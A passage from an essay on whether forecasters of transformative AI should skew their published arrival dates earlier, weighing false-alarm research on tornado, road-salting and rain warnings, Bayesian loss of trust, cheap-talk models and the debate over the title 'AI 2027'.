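People drew opposite lessons from the warning. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei's rivals had backed, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's leader called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Even Amodei's plan is partly competitive. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States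 and its allies, and that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips.

By November, Amodei (2026) was proposing laws that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, and a White House accord had advocated similar steps for the industry. Amodei acknowledged that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices but "also accelerates the field". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says the proposals don't go far enough. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible, and argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown and probably a deal with China.

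So a near date did accompany some real steps towards caution, but it is hard to credit the date for them, because Amodei's warning also came with a specific plan and a recent attack that people could read about. Unlike most forecasters, he also controls a leading AI company. Whether an early date makes a company slow down or speed up probably depends on whether it thinks its rivals would slow down too, and a forecaster can't change that by publishing a different year.

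### Why a successful warning can look wrong

Some preparation doesn't change when AI arrives. If a hospital improves its computer security in response to a forecast, the forecast can still come true. But if governments respond by slowing AI down, AI arrives later than it otherwise would have, and the forecast looks too early because people acted on it.

Suppose AI would arrive in 2032 if forecasters said nothing, and governments respond more strongly the nearer the published date is. For each year by which that date falls before 2040, they delay AI by six months:

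arrival = 2032 + 0.5 × (2040 − published date).

If the forecaster publishes 2032, governments delay AI by four years and it arrives in 2036. If she knows how they will respond, she can avoid this miss by publishing a date around the start of September 2034. That causes a delay of about two years and eight months, so AI arrives when she said it would. Once she has allowed for the response, this is the date she believes, so publishing it isn't a skew.

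Sometimes no date would stay accurate once published. If AI would arrive in 2032 without government action, and governments would delay it until 2036 only if the forecast were earlier than 2035, then publishing 2032 leads to arrival in 2036, and publishing 2036 leads to arrival in 2032. A forecaster can still be accurate by attaching a condition, such as "2032 unless governments slow it down".

Warnings about harm raise the same difficulty. Amodei wrote only that a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet by September 2027. If companies improve their safeguards and no takeover happens by then, critics may say he was wrong. The precautions he asked for might have prevented it, or the danger might never have been as close as he feared. To tell which, investigators would need to know what the models could have done without the safeguards.

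A forecast that speeds up a race has the opposite problem. If publishing a forecast of 2030 attracts enough investment to bring AI forward from 2032 to 2030, the forecaster looks perfectly accurate, even though her forecast was two years too early when she made it and helped bring about what she feared. Grading forecasters only by whether their dates came true would reward her over someone whose warning delayed AI by four years.

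A deliberate skew makes it harder to work out afterwards why a forecast was wrong. In the example with the formula, a forecaster publishes 2030 to encourage preparation, and AI arrives in 2037. Five years of that seven-year miss come from the delay her warning caused and two from the skew. Readers who don't know about the skew can't tell how much of the miss came from her warning succeeding.

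## What a missed date does to a forecaster's credibility

A forecaster who publishes an earlier date than she believes should expect that date to pass without AI arriving. The third premise of the argument for publishing early dates is that the preparation they prompt is worth more than the trust she then loses. That loss depends on how confident she sounded, how closely people were watching, and what they thought of her before.

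### How much trust one miss should cost

Suppose an audience thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be well informed or uninformed. She tells them there is a 70 percent chance that AI will arrive by 2030. If she is well informed, there is a 30 percent chance that it won't. The audience thinks an uninformed source who names a year is right 10 percent of the time, so if she is uninformed, there is a 90 percent chance that AI won't arrive by 2030.

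The year passes without AI. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that she is well informed as

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25.

The audience's trust has fallen from 50 to 25 percent. If she had given a 20 percent chance, it would have fallen only to about 47 percent, because when a well-informed forecaster says 20 percent, the year passes without AI four times out of five.

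| Stated chance of arrival by 2030 | Trust if 2030 passes without AI | Trust if AI arrives by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 67% |
| 70% | 25% | 88% |
| 95% | 5% | 90% |

If a forecaster believes a prediction has a 20 percent chance of coming true but says 70 percent, then by her own estimate she has an 80 percent chance of ending up with 25 percent trust and a 20 percent chance of ending up with 88 percent. Her average trust is then 37.5 percent, compared with 51 percent if she says what she believes.

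Repeated misses make the difference larger. After two separate 70 percent forecasts fail, trust is down to 10 percent. Nine or ten failed 20 percent forecasts would do as much damage as one failed 70 percent forecast.

The forecaster might accept the loss of trust if the skew made people much better prepared. Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and an honest forecast would give a ministry a 30 percent chance of being ready by then. If AI hasn't arrived by 2030, she will have to warn the ministry again, and the chance that it acts on the second warning equals its trust in her. If its earlier preparations are out of date by the time AI arrives, no skew can be worthwhile, even one that makes the ministry certain to be ready by 2030. The skew helps only in the 20 percent of cases where AI arrives by 2030, and it makes the ministry less likely to act on her second warning in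 the other 80 percent.

If the preparations last, the skew needs to raise the chance of readiness only from 30 percent to a little over 45 percent. The third premise is therefore most plausible for lasting preparations, such as a law or a trained staff, and least plausible for safeguards that the ministry would have to rebuild for each generation of AI. But even an increase of 15 percentage points is a lot to expect, given how little Menon and Zhang's participants responded to a difference of 34 years.

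### Studies of false alarms

Real audiences don't apply Bayes' rule, so it matters how they behave after warnings fail. The evacuation siren in Carnation, Washington, has gone off falsely many times. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

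Tornado warnings provide more systematic evidence, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression to test whether tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 caused more casualties in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Other things being equal, they estimated 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods, but they did not observe whether people took shelter.

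For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people shortly after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The estimated effect implies that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of acting by about 18 percent, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39 percent. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about this result, and only 11 percent of the households they tried to reach took part.

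They also found that people had little idea how often warnings were false. Almost 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People's impressions of the false-alarm rate also didn't predict whether they acted. It is hard to see how a rate that people haven't noticed could change their behaviour. They may have absorbed it without being able to report it, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects sheltering.

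Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) found no loss of response to tornado warnings from false alarms. In the summer of 2016, they ran four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where most tornado deaths occur. Participants guessed on average that 39 percent of local warnings were false. The actual rate for their counties averaged about 88 percent and was unrelated to their guesses. The actual rate also didn't predict whether participants said they had taken action after an earlier warning.

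People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. After a false alarm, participants said they would feel much more relief and gratitude than during the warning, but no more anger. About 58 percent agreed that a false alarm made them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, although 44 percent agreed that it made them more critical.

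### The road-salting experiment

An experiment can vary the false-alarm rate while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the participants were 354 psychology students who could earn prize money. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent. Some students received advice on whether to salt.

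One group received 45 recommendations to salt, of which 29 (64 percent) were false alarms. Another received 56, of which 38 (68 percent) were false alarms. According to Insurance Journal, the second group followed the advice less often, trusted it less and earned less. Only two of the 11 extra recommendations were correct, so even a student who followed all 11 would have spent $11,000 to avoid $10,000 in penalties.

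LeClerc and Joslyn summarize their results more cautiously. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to how often students complied or how well they decided. Giving them the probability of freezing improved both. The finding about probabilities is more useful to an AI forecaster, because she has little control over how often AI fails to arrive on time but can always state a probability.

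*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) suggests why stating a probability helps. In its main experiment, 240 students each played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. Before each round, some saw the probability of the loss, some a plain recommendation, some both and the rest neither. The recommendations always followed from the probabilities, so the two should have worked equally well.

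Recommendations were better at keeping players to the choice that was usually best, while probabilities were better at getting them to change it when the forecast justified doing so. The cry-wolf effect was also stronger for recommendations. Bolton and Katok attribute this to false certainty, since a player told to pay without being told the odds has more reason to feel misled when no loss follows. Showing players both a recommendation and a probability captured most of the benefits of each. Qin, who studies weather warnings, cites an earlier experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people lost less trust in an inaccurate forecast if it included a numerical probability.

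An AI forecaster usually wants people to act differently than they otherwise would. These experiments suggest that "a 20 percent chance by 2030, so start preparing now" would serve her better than "2030", both before and after that date.

### Why the tornado studies disagree

Small samples don't explain why Lim and colleagues found no effect, because an effect as large as Trainor and colleagues found would fall well outside the margin of error in either pair of the Lim team's surveys. But the two teams asked about different things. Trainor's team asked about a particular warning within weeks of it, while Lim's participants had to recall what they did after some past tornado, perhaps years earlier, and people may remember themselves as more careful than they were.

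The level of false alarms also differed. For about 30 percent of Lim's participants, every tornado warning in their county over five years had been false. The effect may level off at such high rates, so that a rise from 50 to 70 percent discourages people from responding but a rise from 80 to 100 makes little further difference. People asked what they would do after a false alarm may also give the answer they think is responsible. Other research that Lim and colleagues review is just as divided.

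I think the evidence suggests that people respond somewhat less to warnings after repeated false alarms, but not that they lose trust completely, as in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf". *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing by the UCL Warning Research Centre, likewise concludes that warnings become less effective over time for hazards with many false alarms, and that agencies can limit scepticism by being open about what happened.

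### From many warnings to one event

Three out of four tornado warnings are false alarms, but the correct ones help restore trust. A forecaster of transformative AI can't regain trust this way, because once it arrives, nobody needs another warning. She can only build a record by forecasting smaller things, such as benchmark scores or company revenue, and those forecasts don't show whether her predicted arrival date is accurate.

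People also know that tornadoes exist. A family in Alabama that has sheltered needlessly ten times has still seen tornado damage on the news, and may conclude only that forecasters can't tell which storms are dangerous. Someone who has heard ten wrong dates for an AI event may conclude that it will never happen. The Bayesian example covered only the audience's belief about whether the forecaster was well informed, but a miss may also make the audience doubt the danger itself, even when other people warn of it.

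False tornado warnings are easy to forget, too. Trainor and colleagues note that nobody officially tells the public when a warning turns out to be false, which may be why people underestimate how often it happens. This gives some support to the forum writer who thinks the public forgets failed AI predictions. But AI forecasters, unlike tornado forecasters, have opponents who keep lists of their mistakes, and their audience also hears competing forecasts from people selling AI.

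The damage to a forecaster's credibility also depends on how much people did in response to the forecast. Going to the basement for a tornado warning takes half an hour, while a government that slows down an industry for five years will remember why it did so. Lim's participants felt relieved when no tornado came. A minister who cited a date to defend an unpopular law may instead feel embarrassed when the forecast fails, and her opponents will use it against her.

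On the other hand, an AI forecast can miss narrowly, and people may not count a warning as false if it was a close call, according to research cited by Qin. Suppose a forecaster says AI will be able to replace top scientists by 2030, and it can't. The forecaster will seem less foolish if AI is running whole companies by then than if it has barely improved.

### How many false alarms are worthwhile

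Warnings of rare disasters should usually turn out to be false. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) models this for Whakaari, the New Zealand volcano where 22 people died in 2019. In the model, each false alarm costs $0.5 million, and one missed eruption in five causes a catastrophe costing $20 million. A missed eruption therefore costs $4 million on average, so catching one is worth up to eight false alarms.

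Ardid and colleagues estimate that forecasts could have cut losses at Mount Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, by about 90 percent despite 40 false alarms. They therefore support more cautious warning thresholds, provided that authorities manage the extra alerts so that the public keeps trusting and complying with them.

Skewing forecasts toward earlier dates could backfire if missed dates make people ignore later warnings. One essay on the boy who cried wolf points out that if losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as responding for nothing, the villagers should accept 99 false alarms for every real attack. But if each false alarm made 2 percent of the remaining responders stop coming, only about 14 percent would be left after 99. Forecasters therefore have to account for how much each false alarm reduces the response to later warnings.

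The essay argues that the public, rather than forecasters, should change how they respond to warnings. People now accuse forecasters of crying wolf merely because something they warned of didn't happen, whereas the boy in the fable was lying. If a warning gave a 5 percent chance of disaster, its not happening is hardly evidence against the warning. The essay recommends collecting forecasters' predictions and scoring them properly, so that nobody could dismiss a forecaster after one year without a disaster or excuse her after fifty.

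This is a good defence of honest warnings but not of skewed ones, because under a proper scoring rule a forecaster who shifts her stated probability away from what she believes should expect a worse score.

### Early errors come to light first

If one forecaster predicts that AI will arrive in 2028, another predicts 2045, and it arrives in 2036, the first is eight years too early and the second is nine years too late. But from the end of 2028 until 2036, the first forecaster looks wrong while the second looks sensible. The second forecaster's error becomes clear only when AI arrives, and by then the error has left people unprepared.

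A forecaster who cares more about her reputation than about her readers has a reason to give a later date than she believes. If she says 2045 when she believes 2035, she avoids ten years of possible embarrassment over a missed date. If AI arrives much earlier than 2045, people will be more concerned with its effects than with her forecast.

Climate science may be an example of this. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". They reviewed studies comparing projections with what later happened and found that scientists had underpredicted some key features of global warming, especially in the physical-science reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Overprediction was less common, contrary to what critics who accuse climate scientists of alarmism would expect.

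Brysse and her colleagues suggest that scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation partly caused the underprediction. Scientists who value these norms may demand more evidence for a dramatic result than for a dull one, and may fear that a dramatic claim will damage their credibility with their peers. They need not intend to mislead anyone. But the review can't show how much of the underprediction came from caution rather than ordinary gaps in knowledge, since a model that leaves out a poorly understood process, such as the break-up of an ice sheet, may also predict too little change.

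If AI forecasters are cautious in the same way, the expert dates that readers see are already too late, and readers have a reason to move them earlier. That doesn't give the next forecaster a reason to skew her own date, because she doesn't know how cautious the others were.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that tornado forecasters raised their threshold for issuing a warning, which reduced false alarms but meant they missed more tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that having fewer false alarms had merit. But his 2009 study with Sutter suggests that the gain is small. They estimated that false alarms and warning time affect casualties about equally, so forecasters could not save lives by trading one kind of error for the other. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Joseph Ripberger and others in which both false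 alarms and missed tornadoes reduced people's confidence in the National Weather Service.

Late forecasts of AI can lose credibility before AI arrives, if progress makes them look implausible. Yudkowsky, for example, has already attacked Cotra's 2050 median. But critics of a late date have to argue from trends, which its defenders can dispute for years, whereas if AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, anyone can see that a 2028 forecast missed its date.

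Forecasters who predict late dates also gain little credibility when a year passes without AI. If a forecaster said there was a 2 percent chance of AI by 2028 and it hasn't arrived by then, the audience in the Bayesian example should raise its trust in her only from 50 to 52 percent, because even an uninformed source would probably have been right. Audiences that treat every year without AI as a major success for the sceptics give them too much credit.

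### *AI 2027* and its title

*AI 2027* presents a scenario, and states on its website that it is not a confident prediction. Many readers still took it as a forecast, and some plan to grade it as one. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a forum post, asks people who worry about AI to reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in mid-2025, when the post was written. The post treats *AI 2027* as a timeline that people can check by January 2028, and compares its own proposal to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls too far.

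The writer wants people to agree on a date in advance because AI warnings always seem to get more urgent without anything happening, or so the writer suspects. A set date would make a failed forecast harder to explain away. The writer also foresees the excuse that the scenario might fail because it went viral and people acted on it, and asks readers to decide beforehand how they would tell this apart from a plain mistake.

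The first reply objects that 2028 is a poor test. Most people the replier knows with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and even *AI 2027* put more probability on 2029 than on 2027. The replier estimates that about 80 percent of recorded predictions would give no reason to change strategy just because 2028 had arrived uneventfully.

In the Bayesian example, the loss of trust depends heavily on which forecast the audience thinks it heard. Kokotajlo's earlier distribution gave a 27 percent chance of AI matching top experts by 2028. An audience that knew this should lower its trust from 50 to about 45 percent if the year passes without such AI. An audience that heard "AI 2027" as a 95 percent prediction would lower its trust to 5 percent. The authors' beliefs are the same in both cases, so most of the second audience's lost trust comes from the title and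 the headlines.

The reply to the post is also out of date. In their November 2026 revision, members of the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that doesn't happen, trust in someone who said 35 percent should fall to 42 percent, and trust in someone who said 65 percent should fall to 28 percent. So 2028 has become a serious test of this group, though still not of people with later dates. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so a large deliberate slowdown would void the test. Critics may not accept that, especially if the forecasters mention the condition only after the date has passed.

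Yudkowsky objected to the title "AI 2027" because he thought it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term attention, at the expense of others who were trying to cooperate. He said he hadn't complained at the time because he didn't expect it to change anything, and that he had long been telling people to stop trading timelines. One author, who had for a while preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like", replied that they would probably have changed the published title if Yudkowsky had asked. They had interviewed him early in the project.

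The author later corrected this account after looking up the survey in which the team had chosen the name. The author's first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", which echoed "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 post that had held up fairly well. The second was "Crunchtime 2027". The third, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", was the only one of the three the author later thought would have been better than the final title, and even its proposed web address contained "2027". So the team seems to have been drawn to the year without setting out to trade credibility for attention.

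Others in the discussion defended the title. One participant thought no other title would have attracted as much attention, and that the scenario would probably do more good than harm even if AI took longer, as long as readers understood the dangers. Another thought the year hardly mattered. If AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody still considers it a normal technology, nobody will hold the title against the authors, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have protected their credibility.

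I find this last argument only partly convincing. Readers who follow AI closely probably will judge the authors by how far the technology has come, but a politician who wants to dismiss the whole subject needs only the title and the date. A third participant gave a better reason for naming a year, arguing that people who believe AI is coming soon should say so loudly, so that others can respond with suitable urgency and the believers can be proved wrong. This supports giving an honest early date but counts against skewing it, because missing a date the forecaster never believed wouldn't prove her beliefs wrong.

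### Have AI safety advocates already cried wolf?

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, and governments began to take the subject seriously. One writer warned that this success might have come too soon. The writer thought dangerous AI was probably 15 to 40 years away, and imagined a 2028 in which AI had brought great benefits and some harms, but no catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 would then look silly just as the world entered its most dangerous period and most needed politicians to act together. Leaders might be even harder to persuade than before, because people would remember how silly the first warnings had made others look.

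The writer advised people to say plainly that nobody knew the date and that it could well be more than a decade away, while explaining why some work had to start at once. The writer didn't suggest that anyone hide their views. The writer also urged people worried about extinction to work with those worried about AI's present harms, who in five years might seem to have been right all along.

Several readers doubted that the backlash would come. They argued that even if transformative AI took 20 or 30 years, AI would keep doing impressive things, so the warnings would seem more reasonable each year. The writer agreed that this was a strong counterargument. Another reader disagreed, expecting people to enjoy the benefits, see little harm and conclude that the doomsayers had delayed something wonderful.

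Events in the three years since then support the first group. The attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for a slowdown have made the 2023 statement look less silly than it did at the time. But the writer was worried about a world in which dangerous AI is still decades away, and we can't yet know what people will think in 2040 if it still hasn't arrived.

Some critics say the damage has already happened. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said at a conference in late 2024 that people were starting to discount safety advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world did not end. Another writer, who covers AI safety, looked for failed predictions. None of the critics the writer had collected cited one, and an appeal on Twitter produced no specific prediction of catastrophe that had proved false.

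Some supposed examples of failed catastrophe predictions were not predictions of catastrophe. OpenAI delayed the release of its 2019 model GPT-2 because it feared misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might be five to 20 years away, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043.

The search found some embarrassments. In 2023, for example, a non-profit called The Future Society proposed strict controls on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, although Meta had already released such a model for anyone to download. The writer calls this a mistake that adds to the impression of crying wolf, but insists that calling for a rule is different from predicting disaster without it. The distinction is sound, since people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. But the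 public may miss it if the people calling for the rule speak as though disaster were certain.

The search was also a weak test, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal and many of them probably shared the writer's views. Some well-known dates have yet to pass, including the one in Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan and Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. The writer accepts that if AI able to disempower humanity doesn't emerge within about ten years, it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf. The writer advises stressing uncertainty and spending less effort on naming dates, but having plans ready in case AI comes soon.

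One reader answered that careful hedging doesn't win urgent political action. On this view, overconfidence damages a forecaster's credibility mainly with technical experts, while the people who now matter are voters and officials, who respond to plain language. This is close to the third premise. But in the experiments on salting and on the token game, students with no special expertise responded better to warnings when they saw the odds. Officials also take advice from technical experts, so if a forecaster has lost the experts' trust, they may tell officials to doubt her forecasts, however plainly she states them.

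## How audiences respond when they expect the skew

A skewed forecast changes people's plans by the intended amount only if they take the published date at face value. Readers who know about the skew can subtract it, and those who don't may add their own safety margin to a date that already includes one.

### Double counting of safety margins

The forecaster in the lognormal example has a median wait of 10 years and thinks forecasting a year too late is four times as bad as forecasting a year too early. She publishes her 20 percent date, 4.3 years, without saying that it includes a margin. A ministry planner who weighs the two errors as she does assumes 4.3 years is her median and applies his own margin. The 20 percent date in that distribution is 43 percent of the median, so he prepares for arrival in 1.9 years.

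Neither the forecaster nor the planner would choose to prepare for a date 1.9 years away if they had full information. The forecaster sees less than a 5 percent chance that AI will arrive by then, and preparing for that date makes sense only if being ready a year too late is about 21 times as bad as being ready a year too early. If the planner's boss also mistakes the planner's date for a median and applies the margin again, the ministry will prepare for a date less than ten months away.

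In that example, the second margin raises the planner's average loss only slightly, from 13.8 to 14.8, whereas planning for the median with no margin would raise it to 18.4. The second margin does more harm if the ministry needs three years to prepare and gives up because of it, even though the forecaster sees an 89 percent chance that the ministry would finish in time.

Now suppose the planner has learned that AI forecasters habitually publish their 20 percent date. When he reads 4.3 years, he works out that the median is 10 years, applies his margin once and prepares for 4.3 years. He would have prepared for the same date if the forecaster had published her median, so skewing the forecast gained nothing.

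The expected skew also causes problems for honest forecasters. If an honest forecaster publishes her true median of 10 years, the planner assumes that she has skewed it too and infers a median of 23.2. After applying his margin, he prepares for 10 years, which gives him the average loss of 18.4. With these costs, correcting for a nonexistent skew does more harm than missing a real one. She would have to publish 4.3 years for him to understand that she means 10.

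### Sobel and Crawford's model

When an expert and a decision maker want different things, the expert has a reason to use her information strategically, and the decision maker has a reason to interpret her advice in light of her bias (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007). *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) finds that, in equilibrium, the expert reveals only which interval the truth lies in, and that she can reveal more when the two sides' aims are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

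The result applies to a forecaster who thinks her audience gives too little weight to being late and won't add enough margin even when fully informed. It doesn't apply to the forecaster and planner above, because they agree on how bad each kind of error would be, and she has no reason to mislead him if he will add the margin himself.

Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, and only the forecaster learns the date. Her audience wants to prepare for that date, and its loss is the square of its error. She wants it to prepare for a date one year earlier, and her loss is the square of the gap between that earlier date and the one it prepares for. The audience knows her preference. She can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check her claim.

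When a forecaster wants her audience to believe a date one year too early, her exact dates can't stay credible. If the audience believed every date she gave, she would say 11 years when she knew it was 12. The audience would learn to add a year, so she would say 10, and it would learn to add two. Whatever correction the audience settles on, she does better by naming a date one year earlier than it expects.

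Vague messages can stay credible because they leave her only a few widely spaced dates to choose from. In the most informative case she has three, which can be called "soon", "later" and "last":

- "Soon" covers arrival within 10.7 years, and the audience prepares for the middle of that range, 5.3 years.
- "Later" covers 10.7 to 17.3 years, and the audience prepares for 14.
- "Last" covers 17.3 to 20 years, and the audience prepares for 18.7.

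She has no reason to lie, because she switches from one message to the next at the dates where both are equally good for her. If AI will arrive in 10.7 years, she wants the audience to prepare for 9.7. "Soon" makes it prepare for a date 4.3 years earlier than she wants, and "later" for one 4.3 years later. If AI will arrive any sooner, she prefers "soon" to "later", and if it will take any longer, she prefers "later" to "soon". At 17.3 years, she wants the audience to prepare for 16.3, and "later" and "last" both miss that by 2.3 years.

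The same condition determines the widths. When the true date falls on the boundary between two ranges, each range's midpoint is half that range's width away from it. The forecaster's target is one year before the true date, so for both midpoints to be equally far from her target, the earlier range must be four years wider than the later one. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which applies this to tests of honesty in language models, gives the general rule that neighbouring ranges differ in width by four times the lean. Three ranges of about 2.7, 6.7 and 10.7 years add up to 20. Four ranges would need at least 24 years even if the narrowest had no width, so no fourth message can be credible.

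The warning of early arrival is therefore the least precise of the three. A forecaster who knows that AI will arrive next year has to send the same message as one who knows it will take ten years. The audience prepares for 5.3 years in both cases, because it can't tell a real emergency from her usual skew toward early dates. When she says AI is at least 17 years away, the audience can infer the date much more precisely, because she would prefer it to expect AI sooner.

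She doesn't get the audience to prepare earlier on average, either. Averaged over all possible arrival dates, it prepares for arrival in 10 years, which matches the true average. Her average loss is about 7.4, made up of 6.4 from the audience's remaining uncertainty and 1 from the earlier preparation she wants but doesn't get. If she always told the truth and the audience believed her, her loss would be 1. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023), which compares open persuasion with hidden signalling, likewise describes a sender who chooses to tell the truth even though the sender and receiver want different things.

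A larger lean destroys more information. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives the thresholds at which the number of credible messages falls, and for a 20-year range they produce these results:

| How much sooner the forecaster wants people to act | Most messages that stay credible | Arrival dates covered by the earliest message |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 0 to 8 years |
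| 1 year | 3 | 0 to 10.7 years |
| 2 years | 2 | 0 to 14 years |
| 5 years or more | 1 | 0 to 20 years |

If the forecaster has only one message to send, her audience learns nothing from it. Publishing 4.3 years instead of 10 shifts the forecast by 5.7 years, and if her audience knew she wanted a shift that large, it would have no reason to listen to her.

### Reputation, evidence and trusting readers

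These results depend on strong assumptions, since real audiences seldom know how far a forecaster leans and forecasters don't know the arrival date. Lying also usually carries some penalty, if only because a forecaster's colleagues have heard what she really thinks. *Truth and Deception* (2026) finds that even small penalties for lying can allow the audience to recover all of the sender's information. For example, if each additional year of exaggeration adds a larger penalty than the last, the forecaster may stop at a predictable point, and readers who know that point can subtract the exaggeration to learn what she believes. She then bears the penalty without having persuaded anyone.

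Forecasters can also have reason to be honest when they advise the same audience many times. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies repeated advice in which the two sides can renegotiate after a breach of trust. The expert tells the truth, and the decision maker rewards her by moving partway towards what she wants. With losses like those in the example, the expert never does better than the decision maker under this bargain. An audience whose forecaster wants it to act a year early would therefore act at most six months early. But the bargain depends on future dealings, and a forecaster of transformative AI has only one arrival to forecast.

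Evidence that readers can check also limits the forecaster. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a line of research, which Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, that assumes people can withhold information but can't lie about it. If readers know that a forecaster has evidence and wants them to prepare early, they will take her silence as a sign that the evidence points to a late date. A forecaster with evidence for a date 12 years away would publish it so that readers don't assume 20. When readers expect this, silence suggests a date more than 12 years away, so a forecaster with evidence for 15 has the same reason to publish.

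AI forecasters can publish their models and data in this way, but they can't prove what they believe. When Lifland gives later dates than his group's model produces, readers can check the model but have to take his word for the adjustment.

A skew still works on readers who take every date at face value. Suppose a forecaster believes AI will arrive in 10 years but publishes 8. Half her readers trust the date and prepare for 8 years, while the other half know she leans early. If that second half correctly add back two years, they prepare for 10. If they overestimate the skew and add four, they prepare for 12. In that case the average across all readers is 10 years, the same as with an honest forecast, but the two halves are preparing for dates four years apart.

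The half of the audience that trusts the forecast is unlikely to include the officials and funders whom advocates of an early date most want to influence, because people who follow the field are the most likely to learn about the skew.

### The overstated chance of rain

Readers have a much better chance of discovering a skew in weather forecasts, because they see a new result every day. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 of the channel's forecasts, collected over 14 months from November 2004, with rainfall records from 42 places. When the channel gave a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5 percent of the time. Most of its same-day forecasts between 40 and 90 percent were accurate enough to use without adjustment.

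Bickel and Kim suggest that the skew came from the channel's editing software, not from a wish to protect viewers who would rather carry an umbrella needlessly than get wet. Forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the numbers to fit, including the probability. The program seems to have treated every probability below 30 percent as much the same. So this is evidence that the published numbers were skewed, but not that anyone decided to mislead viewers for their own good.

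The skew could lead viewers to count the same safety margin twice. Suppose a woman would pay $1 to avoid carrying an umbrella and $7 to avoid a soaking. She should carry it whenever the chance of rain is above one in seven, or about 14 percent, and that low threshold is already her safety margin. If the forecast is 20 percent on 100 days, she carries the umbrella every time, which costs her $100. But because the forecast is skewed, it rains on only five or six of those days, so leaving the umbrella at home would have cost her about $39.

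Bickel and Kim didn't study how viewers responded, so their results don't show whether people carried umbrellas too often or had learned to ignore a 20 percent forecast. But a viewer who has read the results can correct for the skew by treating 20 percent as 5.5 percent and keeping her own threshold for carrying an umbrella.

A viewer who expects the skew can't correct for it by lowering every forecast by the same amount. The channel's same-day rain forecasts averaged 8.6 percentage points too high in the warm months but only 2.9 in the cool ones. Nine days ahead, the forecasts were nearly useless at the extremes, since it rained between 12 and 32 percent of the time whatever the channel had predicted. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) later examined almost 13 million rain forecasts from three providers. Readers of AI timelines have no comparable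 record they could use to work out a correction.

### Canada's prudent budgets

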